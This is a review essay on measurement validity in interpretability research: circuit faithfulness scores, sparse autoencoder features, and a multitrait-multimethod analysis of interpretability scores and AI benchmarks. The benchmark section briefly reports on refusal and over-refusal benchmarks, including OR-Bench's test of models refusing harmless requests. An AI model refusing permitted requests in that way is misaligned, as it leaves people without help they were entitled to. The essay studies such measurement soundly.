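A score's absolute value could be unstable and the score could still be useful for picking the better of two circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. Their faithfulness score $F$ is the negative average KL divergence between the full model and the circuit, so higher is better. They computed it on 100 prompts, using resampling, mean ablation or zero ablation.

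They also gave every circuit a behavioural score, $Q$, from 100 different prompts. For most tasks, $Q$ is the share of answers on which the circuit agrees with the full model, including the model's mistakes. For the year-completion task, known as Greater-Than, it is the share of answers with a late enough year. They always calculated $Q$ with resampling, whichever ablation they used for $F$. If $B$ is the circuit with the better behaviour and $W$ is the worse one, faithfulness *misranks* the pair when

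$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad\text{and}\quad F(W) > F(B)$$

The two circuits in each pair were the same size, because a larger circuit might do better just by keeping more of the model.

For one experiment, Geng and colleagues made the circuits themselves, starting from a published circuit and swapping some of its parts for others chosen at random. No search method was involved, so any misranking had to come from the evaluation. These are the percentages of pairs misranked on four tasks with published circuits:

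| Task | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
| Greater-Than | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
| Python documentation | 5.6 | 12.7 | 18.6 |
| Completing acronyms | 7.8 | 20.2 | 33.8 |

On Greater-Than, switching from resampling to zero ablation raised the share of circuit pairs misranked from 4.4 to 53.4 per cent, which is worse than chance. In the pairs that zero ablation misranked, the higher-scoring circuit's $Q$ was on average 25.5 percentage points lower than the other's. On the indirect-object task, however, mean ablation misranked more pairs than zero ablation.

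Geng and colleagues then compared circuits that four automatic search methods had found. One of these, Edge-SP, learns which edges to keep by training a mask over them. The results below are for the same four tasks:

| Search method | Misranked with resampling (%) | Average loss of $Q$ in those pairs (points) | Misranked with zero ablation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 | 1.82 | 44.1 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 24.4 | 1.10 | 37.6 |
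| ACDC | 20.6 | 0.87 | 39.9 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2 | 1.96 | 42.9 |

So even with resampling, the worse circuit ranked higher on faithfulness in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs. Most of these mistakes were small, with a median loss of 0.67 points. On a task with one answer per prompt, $Q$ comes from 300 answers (100 prompts, each with three sources of replacement activity), so 0.67 points is a difference of two answers. Random variation may therefore have decided many of these rankings. The loss was at least five points in 36 pairs with resampling (fewer than 1 per cent of all those compared) and in 506 pairs with zero ablation (nearly 10 per cent).

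Changing the output doesn't solve the problem. With resampling, KL divergence misranked 18.0 per cent of pairs across the four search methods, the logit difference 16.4 per cent and the difference in probability 17.6 per cent. Such similar rates could give the impression that the scores are interchangeable, but they sometimes fail on completely different pairs. Geng and colleagues compared the published Greater-Than circuit with each of 30 circuits that ACDC found, and counted how many of the 30 pairs each score misranked:

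| Ablation | KL divergence | Logit difference | Probability difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Mean | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Zero | 30 | 0 | 0 |

With resampling, KL divergence was right every time and the logit difference was wrong every time. With zero ablation, the reverse was true. This is one of the most extreme cases in the results, and the 30 pairs aren't independent evidence because they all include the same published circuit. Still, the result means a researcher can't choose the best output to read without considering the ablation.

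### Putting signals back

Geng and colleagues blame *context distortion*, in which ablation replaces the signals that a circuit's parts normally receive from the rest of the model. A circuit may score well because it works with the replacement signals rather than because it does what the model does.

To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs from the search results. In every pair, the circuits differed by at least 0.5 points on $Q$, and the worse one had the better faithfulness score on both sets of prompts. They then restored some of the full model's original signals outside the circuits, leaving the circuits unchanged. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections of signals, from about 80 per cent of the available groups down to about 5 per cent. They counted a pair as repaired only if a single selection corrected its ranking on both sets of prompts.

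They repaired 96 of the 100 pairs. In 60 cases, a selection at the 5 per cent level was enough, and it was typically one group of 17 connections. Since nothing else changed, the rankings depended on the signals that ablation had replaced.

It is less clear whether restoring signals made the scores more accurate. The search tried up to 50 selections of signals per pair, so even if each had only a 10 per cent chance of reversing the ranking, one would probably succeed. Checking the new ranking on other prompts rules out a result that depends on particular prompts, but the selection could still favour one circuit by chance. Geng and colleagues didn't run matched random controls. A useful control would apply the same search to pairs that faithfulness had ranked correctly, and count how often restoring signals made the ranking wrong.

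### What makes the better circuit better?

The whole study depends on $Q$, which is itself an ablation score, calculated by resampling everything outside the circuit. The reliability of that procedure is in question, so when the ranking from zero ablation conflicts with $Q$, the conflict might only mean that zero ablation and resampling disagree. If Geng and colleagues had based $Q$ on zero ablation, resampling might have looked like the faulty method. Campbell and Fiske would also expect fewer misrankings in the resampling column, because $F$ and $Q$ share a method there.

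Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without using the same mechanism, and they claim only that faithfulness does not track behaviour. They defend $Q$ as a test that a good circuit should pass, and say that known circuits do pass it. In ten artificial models with known mechanisms, the true circuits agreed with the full model on 97 to 100 per cent of answers. The published indirect-object circuit reached 99 per cent. Damaging a circuit generally lowered its score. When they replaced three quarters of the indirect-object circuit, average agreement fell to 48 per cent.

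This is a reasonable defence, but their own results include two awkward cases. The published circuit for Python documentation agreed with the model on only 34 per cent of answers, and circuits from three of the four search methods did better on average, so either that circuit is poor or $Q$ is a poor test of it. In one of the artificial models, swapping out three quarters of the known circuit lowered average agreement only from 97 to 90 per cent, so losing most of the mechanism barely changed $Q$ there.

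The resampling results are more convincing evidence against faithfulness scores, despite their lower misranking rates, because $F$ and $Q$ used the same kind of ablation and still disagreed. Part of that disagreement comes from the outputs they compare, since the size of a change in probability doesn't determine whether the top answer changes.

### The right outputs by the wrong route

Both $F$ and $Q$ compare outputs, so neither tests what Olah calls mechanistic faithfulness, which is whether a replacement uses the same mechanism as the original. In Olah's toy model, which Anthropic published in 2025, the replacement matches the original's outputs but uses a different mechanism.

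A simple invented case shows how this can happen. Suppose the original network copies three numbers, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, to three outputs, each by a separate route. In the training data, either one number is between 0 and 1 and the others are 0, or all three are 1. A replacement network could use these four units:

- A unit with the value $\max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$, which it sends to all three outputs.
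- One unit for each output, which copies a number only when it appears alone. For the first output, its value is $\max(0,\; x_1 - x_2 - x_3)$.

The replacement gives the same outputs as the original on every input in the training data, so any score that compares their outputs on that data will be perfect. When all three numbers are 1, the replacement needs only one active unit, while the original needs three routes. Researchers usually train replacement networks to keep few units active because the results are easier to read, and that training would favour the shortcut.

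The difference appears when someone changes the first number from 1 to 0 and leaves the other two at 1. The original network's first output falls to 0 and its other two stay at 1, but all three of the replacement's outputs fall to 0.

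## What counts as a feature?

The replacement network that copied three numbers by a shortcut has a unit that is active only when all three numbers are 1. That property of the input is easy to understand, and the unit detects it reliably, but the original network never computes it. Whether the unit represents a feature depends on what a researcher means by "feature".

In *feature attribution*, a feature is an input variable, such as a pixel or a word. It exists before anyone trains a model. Researchers who study a model's internals use the word for something inside the model, and Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list four things it can be:

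- A *neuron*, one of the individual numbers that make up a layer's activations.
- A *direction* in activation space. If a layer's activations are 1,000 numbers, they mark a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions. The model might record "positive sentiment" by how far the point lies along some line through that space.
- A *unit of a sparse autoencoder*, now the most common meaning.
- A *node in a circuit*.

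Joshi and colleagues themselves define a feature more broadly, as any subspace of the model's representations, meaning a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent. They leave the question of whether a given subspace means anything to experiment.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three other definitions and found fault with all of them. If a feature is any function of the input, then "cat" and "car" are features, but so is an arbitrary mixture of the two. The second definition, a property that people can understand, leaves out anything a model discovers before people do. For example, AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist yet understands. The third definition, which they use in the rest of the paper, is a property that a large enough network would reliably give a neuron of its own.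 Curves qualify, since neurons that detect them turn up in many image models. Elhage and colleagues admit that this definition is slightly circular. It also makes it hard to show that a property is not a feature, because a larger network might still give it a neuron.

A network's size matters because a small network can store more features than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* calls this *superposition*. In one of the paper's toy networks, when each feature was absent from 90 per cent of inputs, two dimensions held five features, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. Superposition would explain why single neurons are hard to interpret, and it is the main reason researchers turned from neurons to directions.

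*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, defines a feature more strictly, as a geometric structure in activation space whose activity both predicts a concept and causally affects how the model expresses it. A concept is any reusable unit of information, with or without a human name. The review doesn't always follow these definitions. It also says that features correspond to human-interpretable concepts, and it discusses "dead features", autoencoder units that never or almost never activate and can make up 10 to 50 per cent of a badly tuned dictionary. A unit that never activates can't predict or cause anything, so it isn't a feature by the review's own definition.

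### The letter S in "short"

Suppose a researcher wants the feature for "begins with S" in a language model that has just read the word "short". Each meaning picks out a different object:

| Meaning of "feature" | What it selects | What happens with "short" |
|---|---|---|
| Input variable | The token "short" | An attribution method can score the token but not its first letter |
| Property that people recognise | Beginning with S | The word has it, whether or not the model registers it |
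| Neuron | The neuron that responds most to S-words | It may respond, but perhaps also to unrelated things |
| Direction | The line that best separates S-words from other words | The word lies far along it |
| Autoencoder unit | The unit that researchers label "begins with S" | It may be silent, because a unit for "short" is active instead |
| Node in a circuit | Whichever parts affect the answer on one task, such as spelling | This may be the unit for "short" |
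| Whatever the model itself uses | Possibly a grouping of letters that has no human name | Nobody knows in advance |

The most awkward conflict is between defining a feature as a direction and defining it as an autoencoder unit, because researchers often use autoencoders to find directions. The conflict results from the design and training objective of autoencoders, not from a malfunction.

### What the training objective favours

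For each activation $h$, a sparse autoencoder's *encoder* computes a strength $z_i \geq 0$ for every unit $i$, and most of these strengths are zero. Each unit also has a fixed direction $d_i$. The *decoder* multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results to get a reconstruction $\hat{h}$. Leaving out a constant that the decoder adds, the standard version minimises the average of

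$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i, \qquad \text{where } \hat{h} = \sum_i z_i d_i$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions and the second penalises activity, so a larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active units but less accurate reconstructions. Researchers fix the length of every direction at 1 because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller. *TopK* autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ strongest units.

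Neither version covers meaning or what the model's later layers do with the activation. Researchers hope that the sparsest accurate reconstruction will consist of the model's own features, but the objective can favour a reconstruction that does not.

Take an invented model whose activations have two numbers. The first is 1 for every word that begins with S, and the second is 1 only for "short". So "sun" is (1, 0) and "short" is (1, 1). Two dictionaries can reproduce both words perfectly:

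| Directions in the dictionary | Active for "sun" | Active for "short" | Penalty for "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | S unit | S unit and "short" unit | $2\lambda$ |
| (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | S unit | "short" unit only | $1.41\lambda$ |

The second dictionary has the lower penalty, so training favours it, and its S unit does not activate on "short". Researchers call this *feature absorption* because the specific unit's direction now includes part of the general unit's direction. A TopK autoencoder limited to one active unit per word couldn't use the first dictionary, because "short" needs two active units there.

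To detect absorption, researchers compare the unit with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples. In the invented model, a probe can use the first number to correctly mark "short" as an S-word. Ablating the S unit on "short" changes nothing, because its strength is already zero, so without the probe a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model ignores the word's first letter.

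The same pressure toward sparsity can produce units for combinations of properties. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) describes a model that stores three colours and three shapes. Six units are enough to represent them, but a blue square then needs two active units. An autoencoder with nine units can be sparser by giving each combination its own unit, so that only one is active at a time, even if the model stores colour and shape separately.

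### Training again with another seed

Training several autoencoders on the same model measures the reliability of the method, since the model doesn't change between runs.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares two autoencoders trained on one layer of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 units and processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting values. An algorithm then paired units across the two autoencoders to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. It did this once for the patterns that units detect (the encoder) and once for the directions they write (the decoder). A unit counted as shared if both pairings matched it with the same unit, each with a *cosine similarity* of at least 0.7. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions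 at right angles, so 0.7 allows an angle of about 46 degrees.

Only 42 per cent of units met this standard. For autoencoders with 131,000 units on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the units in a typical autoencoder had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched units looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and that description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting when the unit was active. Its assigned partner in the other autoencoder responded to characters inside longer words, often in other languages.

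The overlap fell with larger dictionaries and more active units per input, and rose with longer training. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found an overlap above 90 per cent, but they used smaller autoencoders with the activity penalty instead of TopK.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that a unit had, on average, about a 75 per cent chance of reappearing in another run. This is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's figure of 42 per cent, because the two studies used different models and settings. Gerasimov and colleagues also compared only the directions that units write, while Paulo and Belrose required the patterns that units detect to match as well.

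Most units in the GPT-2 study reappeared either in nearly every run (stable units) or in almost none (unstable units). The unstable units mattered much less to the model's predictions. Removing them did less damage than removing stable units, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable units for every stable one to make up for their rarity. Unstable units also responded more often to surface details, such as fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation.

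Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable units are different ways of dividing up the same region of activation space. Two runs could then produce units that don't match individually but together cover the same region. Their evidence is that the unstable units from one run spanned a space very similar to the one spanned by those from another. The similarity is less striking because the space took up roughly 60 per cent of the available dimensions, and even a random space of that size would capture, on average, about 60 per cent of a direction's squared length.

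If Joshi and colleagues are right, the meaning of the seed results depends on how "feature" is defined. If each autoencoder unit counts as a feature, the features changed from run to run although the language model didn't. Under their definition, the shared region is a feature, and it was stable.

Good reconstruction does not guarantee stable units either. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on different amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For a variant of TopK on Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction was almost as good with 50 million tokens, but only 29 per cent of units matched by Paulo and Belrose's standard. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was modestly worse and only 2 per cent of units matched.

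Even those figures may be too high. Ghosh and colleagues give three examples of matched pairs from another type of autoencoder, and in two of them the matched units have the same index number in both dictionaries. With thousands of units, that would be very unlikely unless both autoencoders started from the same random values, which can produce agreement by itself. Paulo and Belrose suspect that shared starting values explain why an earlier study could match units so well between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, since DeepMind had used the same seed for every autoencoder in that collection.

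### Larger dictionaries

Some researchers hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find the model's true features. Leask and colleagues call such units *canonical* if they form a unique and complete set and can't be divided. To test for completeness, they added units from larger autoencoders to smaller ones. The autoencoders were trained on GPT-2 small and ranged from 768 to 98,304 units. Some of the added units improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction because they carried information it had lacked. Others made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated information it already had.

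To find out whether units could be divided, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. The second autoencoder split a unit for "Einstein" into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They concluded that simply training larger autoencoders probably won't produce canonical units, and they advise researchers to choose a size that suits the task.

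Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. They assume that activations are sums of a few fixed "atomic" directions, and prove that, under certain conditions, larger autoencoders recover more of these atoms, beginning with the most common. If the assumption and conditions hold, many units in a small autoencoder should persist in every larger one.

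They tested this on two embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare them. In a dictionary of 4,096 units, 73 per cent of the directions for one model and 69 per cent for the other had a match in all five larger dictionaries, which had up to 131,072 units. Comparing units by activity instead of direction gave 60 and 66 per cent. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions, compared with at most 15 per cent for principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions in a set of data.

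This is good evidence that common patterns are stable, and it fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable units are rarer. It is much weaker evidence about the rest of a large dictionary, because the persistent units, about 2,900 of them, make up only 2 per cent of the largest dictionary.

Peng and colleagues also found a real case that resembles the invented one with "short". In a 512-unit dictionary, a unit for the initial letter "a" responded to 96 per cent of the words beginning with "ab" and 99 per cent of those beginning with "as". In a 2,048-unit dictionary, each group had its own unit, and the general unit responded to only 24 per cent of the "ab" words and 39 per cent of the "as" words. At the largest sizes, the autoencoders again got better at detecting "a" in general. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller autoencoders more active units per text, as expected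 if the limit on active units had caused it.

The two papers break up units in opposite directions. Leask and colleagues describe units from large dictionaries as combinations of units like those in small ones. Peng and colleagues describe units from smaller dictionaries as combinations of units from their largest, which they use as stand-ins for atoms. For example, they break up a "transform" unit from one of the smaller dictionaries into units for mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers franchise, among others.

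Both kinds of breakdown are possible because "blue square" combines "blue" and "square", while "blue" is what blue squares, blue circles and blue triangles have in common. Successfully breaking up a unit therefore doesn't show which units are basic. Peng and colleagues prove that only one dictionary can be the most economical, but their proof assumes that atomic features exist.

### Finding a unit and changing it

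Researchers usually look for the units behind a behaviour by checking which ones are active when it occurs. They then strengthen or ablate those units to change the behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) tests how well a unit's activity predicts the effect of strengthening or ablating it. The study uses autoencoders for four language models and eleven tasks, such as naming capital cities and doing simple sums.

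One of their examples shows that a number inside a model can predict the output without affecting it. Suppose two numbers are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. The first predicts the output perfectly, but changing it does nothing. Running the model on more prompts and observing it won't reveal this, because the numbers never differ.

Something similar happened when Gemma 2 9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak", giving "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the unit ranked first on a discovery score barely changed that probability, while ablating the unit ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this prompt after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

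For that, they compared two ways of predicting an intervention's effect. One fits a linear probe to the relation between a unit's activity and the output, then reads off the expected change. The other uses the gradient of the output $F$ with respect to the activations $h$. If the intervention changes the activations by $\Delta(h)$, the predicted effect is

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(h)^{\top}\, \nabla F(h)\right]$$

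averaged over prompts. In the table, the first column of figures is for adding a unit's direction to the activations, and the other two are for ablating single units:

| Model | Gradient's estimate as a share of the probe's (median, %) | Gradient predicts the right direction (%) | Probe predicts the right direction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6 | 92 | 21 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.2 | 91 | 22 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.8 | 93 | 17 |
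| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2 | 97 | 35 |

The probe appears to do worse than a coin toss partly because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of no change as wrong. Their probe reads only the last position in the prompt, so it has to predict no change for any unit that is active only at earlier positions. A probe that averaged over positions mostly fixed this, but it still overestimated the effects overall.

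The gradient also has a built-in advantage because it is calculated for the same intervention whose effect it predicts, so its predictions must match the actual effects for tiny changes. Ablations are a fairer test because they can be larger, and the gradient still predicted their effects well. But when Guo and colleagues pushed units to five times their highest observed activity, most of the gradient's predictions were off by more than half.

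The choice of score also affects which units researchers pick. Guo and colleagues used the gradient to choose groups of up to ten units, then ablated them on new prompts. This had larger effects than ablating groups chosen by correlation, in every combination of model and task. Barez and colleagues require a feature to be both predictive and causally relevant, and these results show that being predictive is poor evidence of being causally relevant.

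### How loose should the definition be?

Elhage and colleagues thought it was probably important not to commit to a definition too early, and later work gives them some support. Leask and colleagues mention a finding that a group of autoencoder units in GPT-2 represents the days of the week as a circle. If researchers had defined a feature as a single direction in 2022, they would have had to count the circle as several features or none. Requiring features to make sense to people would also rule out cases like AlphaFold's possible chemical structure before anyone had looked for them.

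Using "feature" loosely does more harm in a firm claim. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses some requests. If a pattern in one layer's activations predicts refusals, a researcher can say that refusal is readable from that layer. If adding the pattern makes the model refuse, the researcher can say that the intervention works on the prompts tested. Neither result shows that the pattern is the mechanism the model normally uses to refuse. Yet people could call the pattern "the refusal feature" whether it predicts refusals, causes them when added, or is the model's normal mechanism. Joshi and colleagues argue that this makes results hard to compare across papers and encourages researchers to use evidence for one claim to support a stronger one.

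A convincing description of a unit isn't enough to show that the unit is a feature. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a study of autoencoders trained on language models with random weights. The language models had learned nothing, but the autoencoders' units still received plausible explanations.

A loose definition of "feature" is mostly harmless while researchers are exploring a model. It causes more trouble when they count features, claim that two models share them or report that a feature is absent. According to Paulo and Belrose, many researchers hope to list all of a model's features, which might let them verify, for example, that the model will never lie. But in Paulo and Belrose's experiment, about a third of each autoencoder's units appeared in none of the other eight. An auditor who found no unit for deception in one of those autoencoders couldn't safely assume that another would have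 none.

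## What would a test of convergent and discriminant validity show?

Two autoencoders can yield different features for the same model, and two ablation methods can rank the same circuits differently. A single discrepancy like this might arise because the measures are noisy, because they capture different properties, or because each mostly reflects the procedure used. Campbell and Fiske designed the multitrait-multimethod matrix to separate these possibilities by measuring several traits with several methods.

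### Hungry rats and thirsty rats

One of their examples comes from a 1937 study of rats. The experimenter measured hunger and thirst with an obstruction box, where a rat has to cross a barrier to get what it wants, and with an activity wheel, which records how much it runs. The matrix has four kinds of cell:

| Kind of comparison | Example | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait, same method (reliability) | Hunger in the wheel, tested twice | 0.83 |
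| Same trait, different methods | Hunger in the box and hunger in the wheel | 0.48 |
| Different traits, same method | Hunger and thirst in the wheel | 0.87 |
| Different traits, different methods | Hunger in the box and thirst in the wheel | 0.35 |

Campbell and Fiske apply four criteria:

- Two methods should agree about the same trait. Hunger passes, because 0.48 is well above zero.
- That agreement should exceed the correlations between different traits measured by different methods. Hunger passes again. Thirst fails, because its two measures correlate at only 0.33.
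- It should also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. Hunger fails badly, with 0.48 against 0.87.
- The traits should be related in the same pattern whichever method the researcher uses. Checking this takes at least three traits, since two traits have only one correlation between them.

In the wheel test, rats' hunger scores were as closely related to their thirst scores as to their hunger scores on a retest. The wheel presumably measured how active a rat was more than how hungry or thirsty it was.

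Campbell and Fiske found that tests often fail the second criterion, though it may seem too easy to be worth checking. The ratings of machine-written summaries that Xiao and colleagues reanalysed also include a failure. One expert's fluency ratings correlated at 0.53 and 0.63 with the other two experts' fluency ratings, but at 0.74 with another expert's relevance ratings. All these ratings were highly consistent, so noise is an unlikely explanation.

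Psychologists still read the matrix in much the same way. In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) add significance tests and a correction for measurement error. They also question the assumption that differences between methods are only a nuisance. Their main example uses data on 18,047 students and compares traits such as interest and enjoyment across five school subjects, which take the place of methods. A student can enjoy physics but not biology, so a difference between subjects need not be measurement error. Differences between ablations can be just as meaningful, since a circuit may need parts under zero ablation that it doesn't need under mean ablation.

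### Two hundred concepts in a small model

*Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* probably contains the closest thing to this test in interpretability. It treats each of 100 neurons and 100 sparse autoencoder units from the third layer of Pythia-70M as a concept, and scores each concept for faithfulness and readability.

Each faithfulness measure combined a way of changing the concept with a way of measuring the effect. The change was either a tiny push in the concept's direction or an ablation that removed the direction completely. For an activation $h$ and a concept direction $v$, the simplest form of the ablation is

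$$h' = h - \frac{v^{\top}h}{v^{\top}v}\,v$$

The effect was measured as the change in the model's training loss, the KL divergence between the old and new outputs, or the change in the raw score of either the predicted or the correct token. One of the eight combinations was too slow to compute, which left seven measures. The readability measures mostly scored how similar in meaning a concept's most strongly associated words were.

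The study first discarded any measure with a reliability below 0.9. This removed one faithfulness measure, two readability measures based on how often words occur together, and a readability score from GPT-4. The study then compared how the remaining measures ranked the concepts, using *Kendall's tau*, which is the share of pairs of concepts that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

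The faithfulness measures had an average tau of about 0.5 with one another, which means that two measures typically ranked about three in four pairs the same way. Their tau with readability was between 0.0 and 0.3. Two other layers of Pythia and one layer of GPT-2 gave similar results.

This is evidence of convergence, but the faithfulness measures agreed more when they changed the concept or measured the effect in the same way. Campbell and Fiske would expect that from method variance. The average of 0.5 therefore combines some fairly easy comparisons with harder ones.

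The low correlations with readability are much weaker evidence of discriminant validity. Measuring faithfulness involves changing activations and observing the output, while measuring readability involves comparing the meanings of words. The two kinds of measures differ in both trait and method, so the study fills only the cells of the matrix where low correlations are easiest to get. It has no measure of a different trait that uses the same procedure as the faithfulness measures.

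A harder test would be to distinguish faithfulness from fragility, meaning how easily a disturbance changes the model's output. Suppose a concept is mostly active in texts where almost any disturbance changes the output. Ablating the concept would then have a large effect even if the model made little use of it. Researchers could measure fragility by pushing the activations the same distance in random directions on the same texts. If faithfulness scores correlated as closely with fragility as with one another, there would be little reason to call them measures of faithfulness.

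Mixing neurons and autoencoder units may also have raised the correlations. The autoencoder units did better on average on every measure the study used to compare the two groups. If the matrix pools both groups, that gap alone would raise the correlations. A separate matrix for each group would avoid the problem.

### Benchmarks that share a format

In a larger study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied the same reasoning to tests of AI models, running 53 language models on 56 benchmarks. They dropped four benchmarks on which the models barely differed and four whose results seemed to depend on how models formatted their answers. They labelled the remaining 48 with concepts such as reasoning, knowledge and bias, and checked whether benchmarks with the same label ranked the models similarly.

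Correlations between safety benchmarks labelled "refusal" were often near or below zero, as were those between safety benchmarks labelled "bias". Among the capability benchmarks, reasoning benchmarks agreed with one another, but they correlated about as closely with knowledge benchmarks, so there was little sign that the two groups measured separate abilities.

Desai and colleagues also compared the effects of concept and method, using benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. The benchmarks came in three formats: multiple choice, free answers marked by exact match, and free answers marked by another language model. Sharing a format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a concept, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When they classified formats only by whether a language model marked the answers, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and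 the one for concept fell to −0.058. The format effect is convincing, but the size of the concept effect depends on how one defines a method.

The correlations also gave reason to doubt the names of some individual benchmarks. In one item from BBQ, a bias benchmark, John and Maria often go to the gym together, and the model must answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15. By contrast, OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, fitted its own label much better than any capability label.

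Benchmarks for refusal and over-refusal tended to rank the models in opposite orders. Desai and colleagues treat refusal and over-refusal as two concepts, but a single trait, willingness to refuse, would produce the same pattern if it raised scores on one kind of benchmark and lowered them on the other.

The study isn't a full multitrait-multimethod design, because the benchmarks weren't designed to cover every combination of concept and format. The results also aren't adjusted for general ability, which helps a model on almost any benchmark. A circuit's size can have a similar effect.

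### Tasks as traits

The matrix can also compare circuits. Mechanistic Validity, a website that proposes standards for interpretability research, treats the circuits for different tasks as the traits and the ways of finding them as the methods. Two methods should then find similar circuits for the same task, and those circuits should be more alike than the ones a single method finds for different tasks.

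In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found the reverse. They searched five models for circuits on six tasks, including addition, science questions and identifying indirect objects. They used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients and a second method, relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different signal passed back through the model. For circuits made of attention heads and MLPs, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23. The circuits that edge attribution patching found for different tasks had an index of 0.56.

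Ablating those circuits gave similar results. With the first method, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. With relevance patching, the difference was 5.4 points.

The circuits for different tasks shared many MLPs, which may do general-purpose work that every task needs, so the high overlap between tasks isn't necessarily a fault of the method. But in that case both methods should have found those MLPs, and the low overlap between methods suggests that at least one of them often missed some. Circuits made of single neurons showed better discriminant validity, because they were much more specific to their tasks, but worse convergent validity, because the two methods agreed on them even less, with an index of 0.16.

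Mechanistic Validity's *Construct Validity* turns these ideas into pass marks. It requires a Jaccard index of at least 0.5 between circuits found by two independent kinds of method, such as interventions and direct analysis of the model's weights. For task specificity, it compares a circuit's faithfulness on its own task with its faithfulness on a related one:

$$S = \frac{F_{\text{own}} - F_{\text{related}}}{F_{\text{own}}}$$

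A circuit passes if $S$ is above 0, and a value above 0.5 counts as strong. For example, a circuit with faithfulness of 0.9 on its own task and 0.6 on the other has an $S$ of 0.33, which is moderate on the site's scale.

These proposals are useful, but the thresholds are the site's own and can be misleading. Two random circuits would have an expected index of about 0.5, enough to pass, if each contained two thirds of a model's parts, but only about 0.05 if each contained a tenth. The overlap threshold is therefore much stricter for small circuits than for large ones. The specificity ratio also depends on the faithfulness score, so it will change with the type of ablation.

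Another problem with the site's formula for the matrix is that it requires circuits for different tasks to be more alike when they come from the same method than from different methods. Campbell and Fiske don't require this, and methods with no bias of their own wouldn't meet the requirement.

### A matrix for circuit scores

Nobody appears to have published a full matrix for the scores researchers give to circuits. Geng and colleagues compared many circuits of equal size under three kinds of ablation, but didn't include completeness as a second trait. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) crossed seven choices, including the search objective, the type of ablation and the output measure, for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Pairs of combinations led to different claims about the model 73 per cent of the time. Of the two most common claims, one placed the behaviour in early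 layers and the other in late layers. But Mahale compared circuits and the claims based on them, and did not test whether different scores measure the same property.

The missing test would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could collect 300 circuits for one task in one model, all with the same number of edges. Some would come from search methods and others from replacing parts of a published circuit, so that the circuits ranged from good to poor.

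They would then score every circuit for faithfulness and completeness as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* does, following Marks and colleagues. They would compute both scores twice, once with mean ablation and once with resampling, and subtract completeness from 1 so that higher is better for both traits. Repeating the procedure on new prompts would give the reliabilities.

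The numbers in this example are invented, with reliabilities in brackets:

| | Faithfulness, mean ablation | Completeness, mean ablation | Faithfulness, resampling | Completeness, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, mean ablation | (0.80) | | | |
| Completeness, mean ablation | 0.60 | (0.80) | | |
| Faithfulness, resampling | 0.35 | 0.20 | (0.80) | |
| Completeness, resampling | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.55 | (0.80) |

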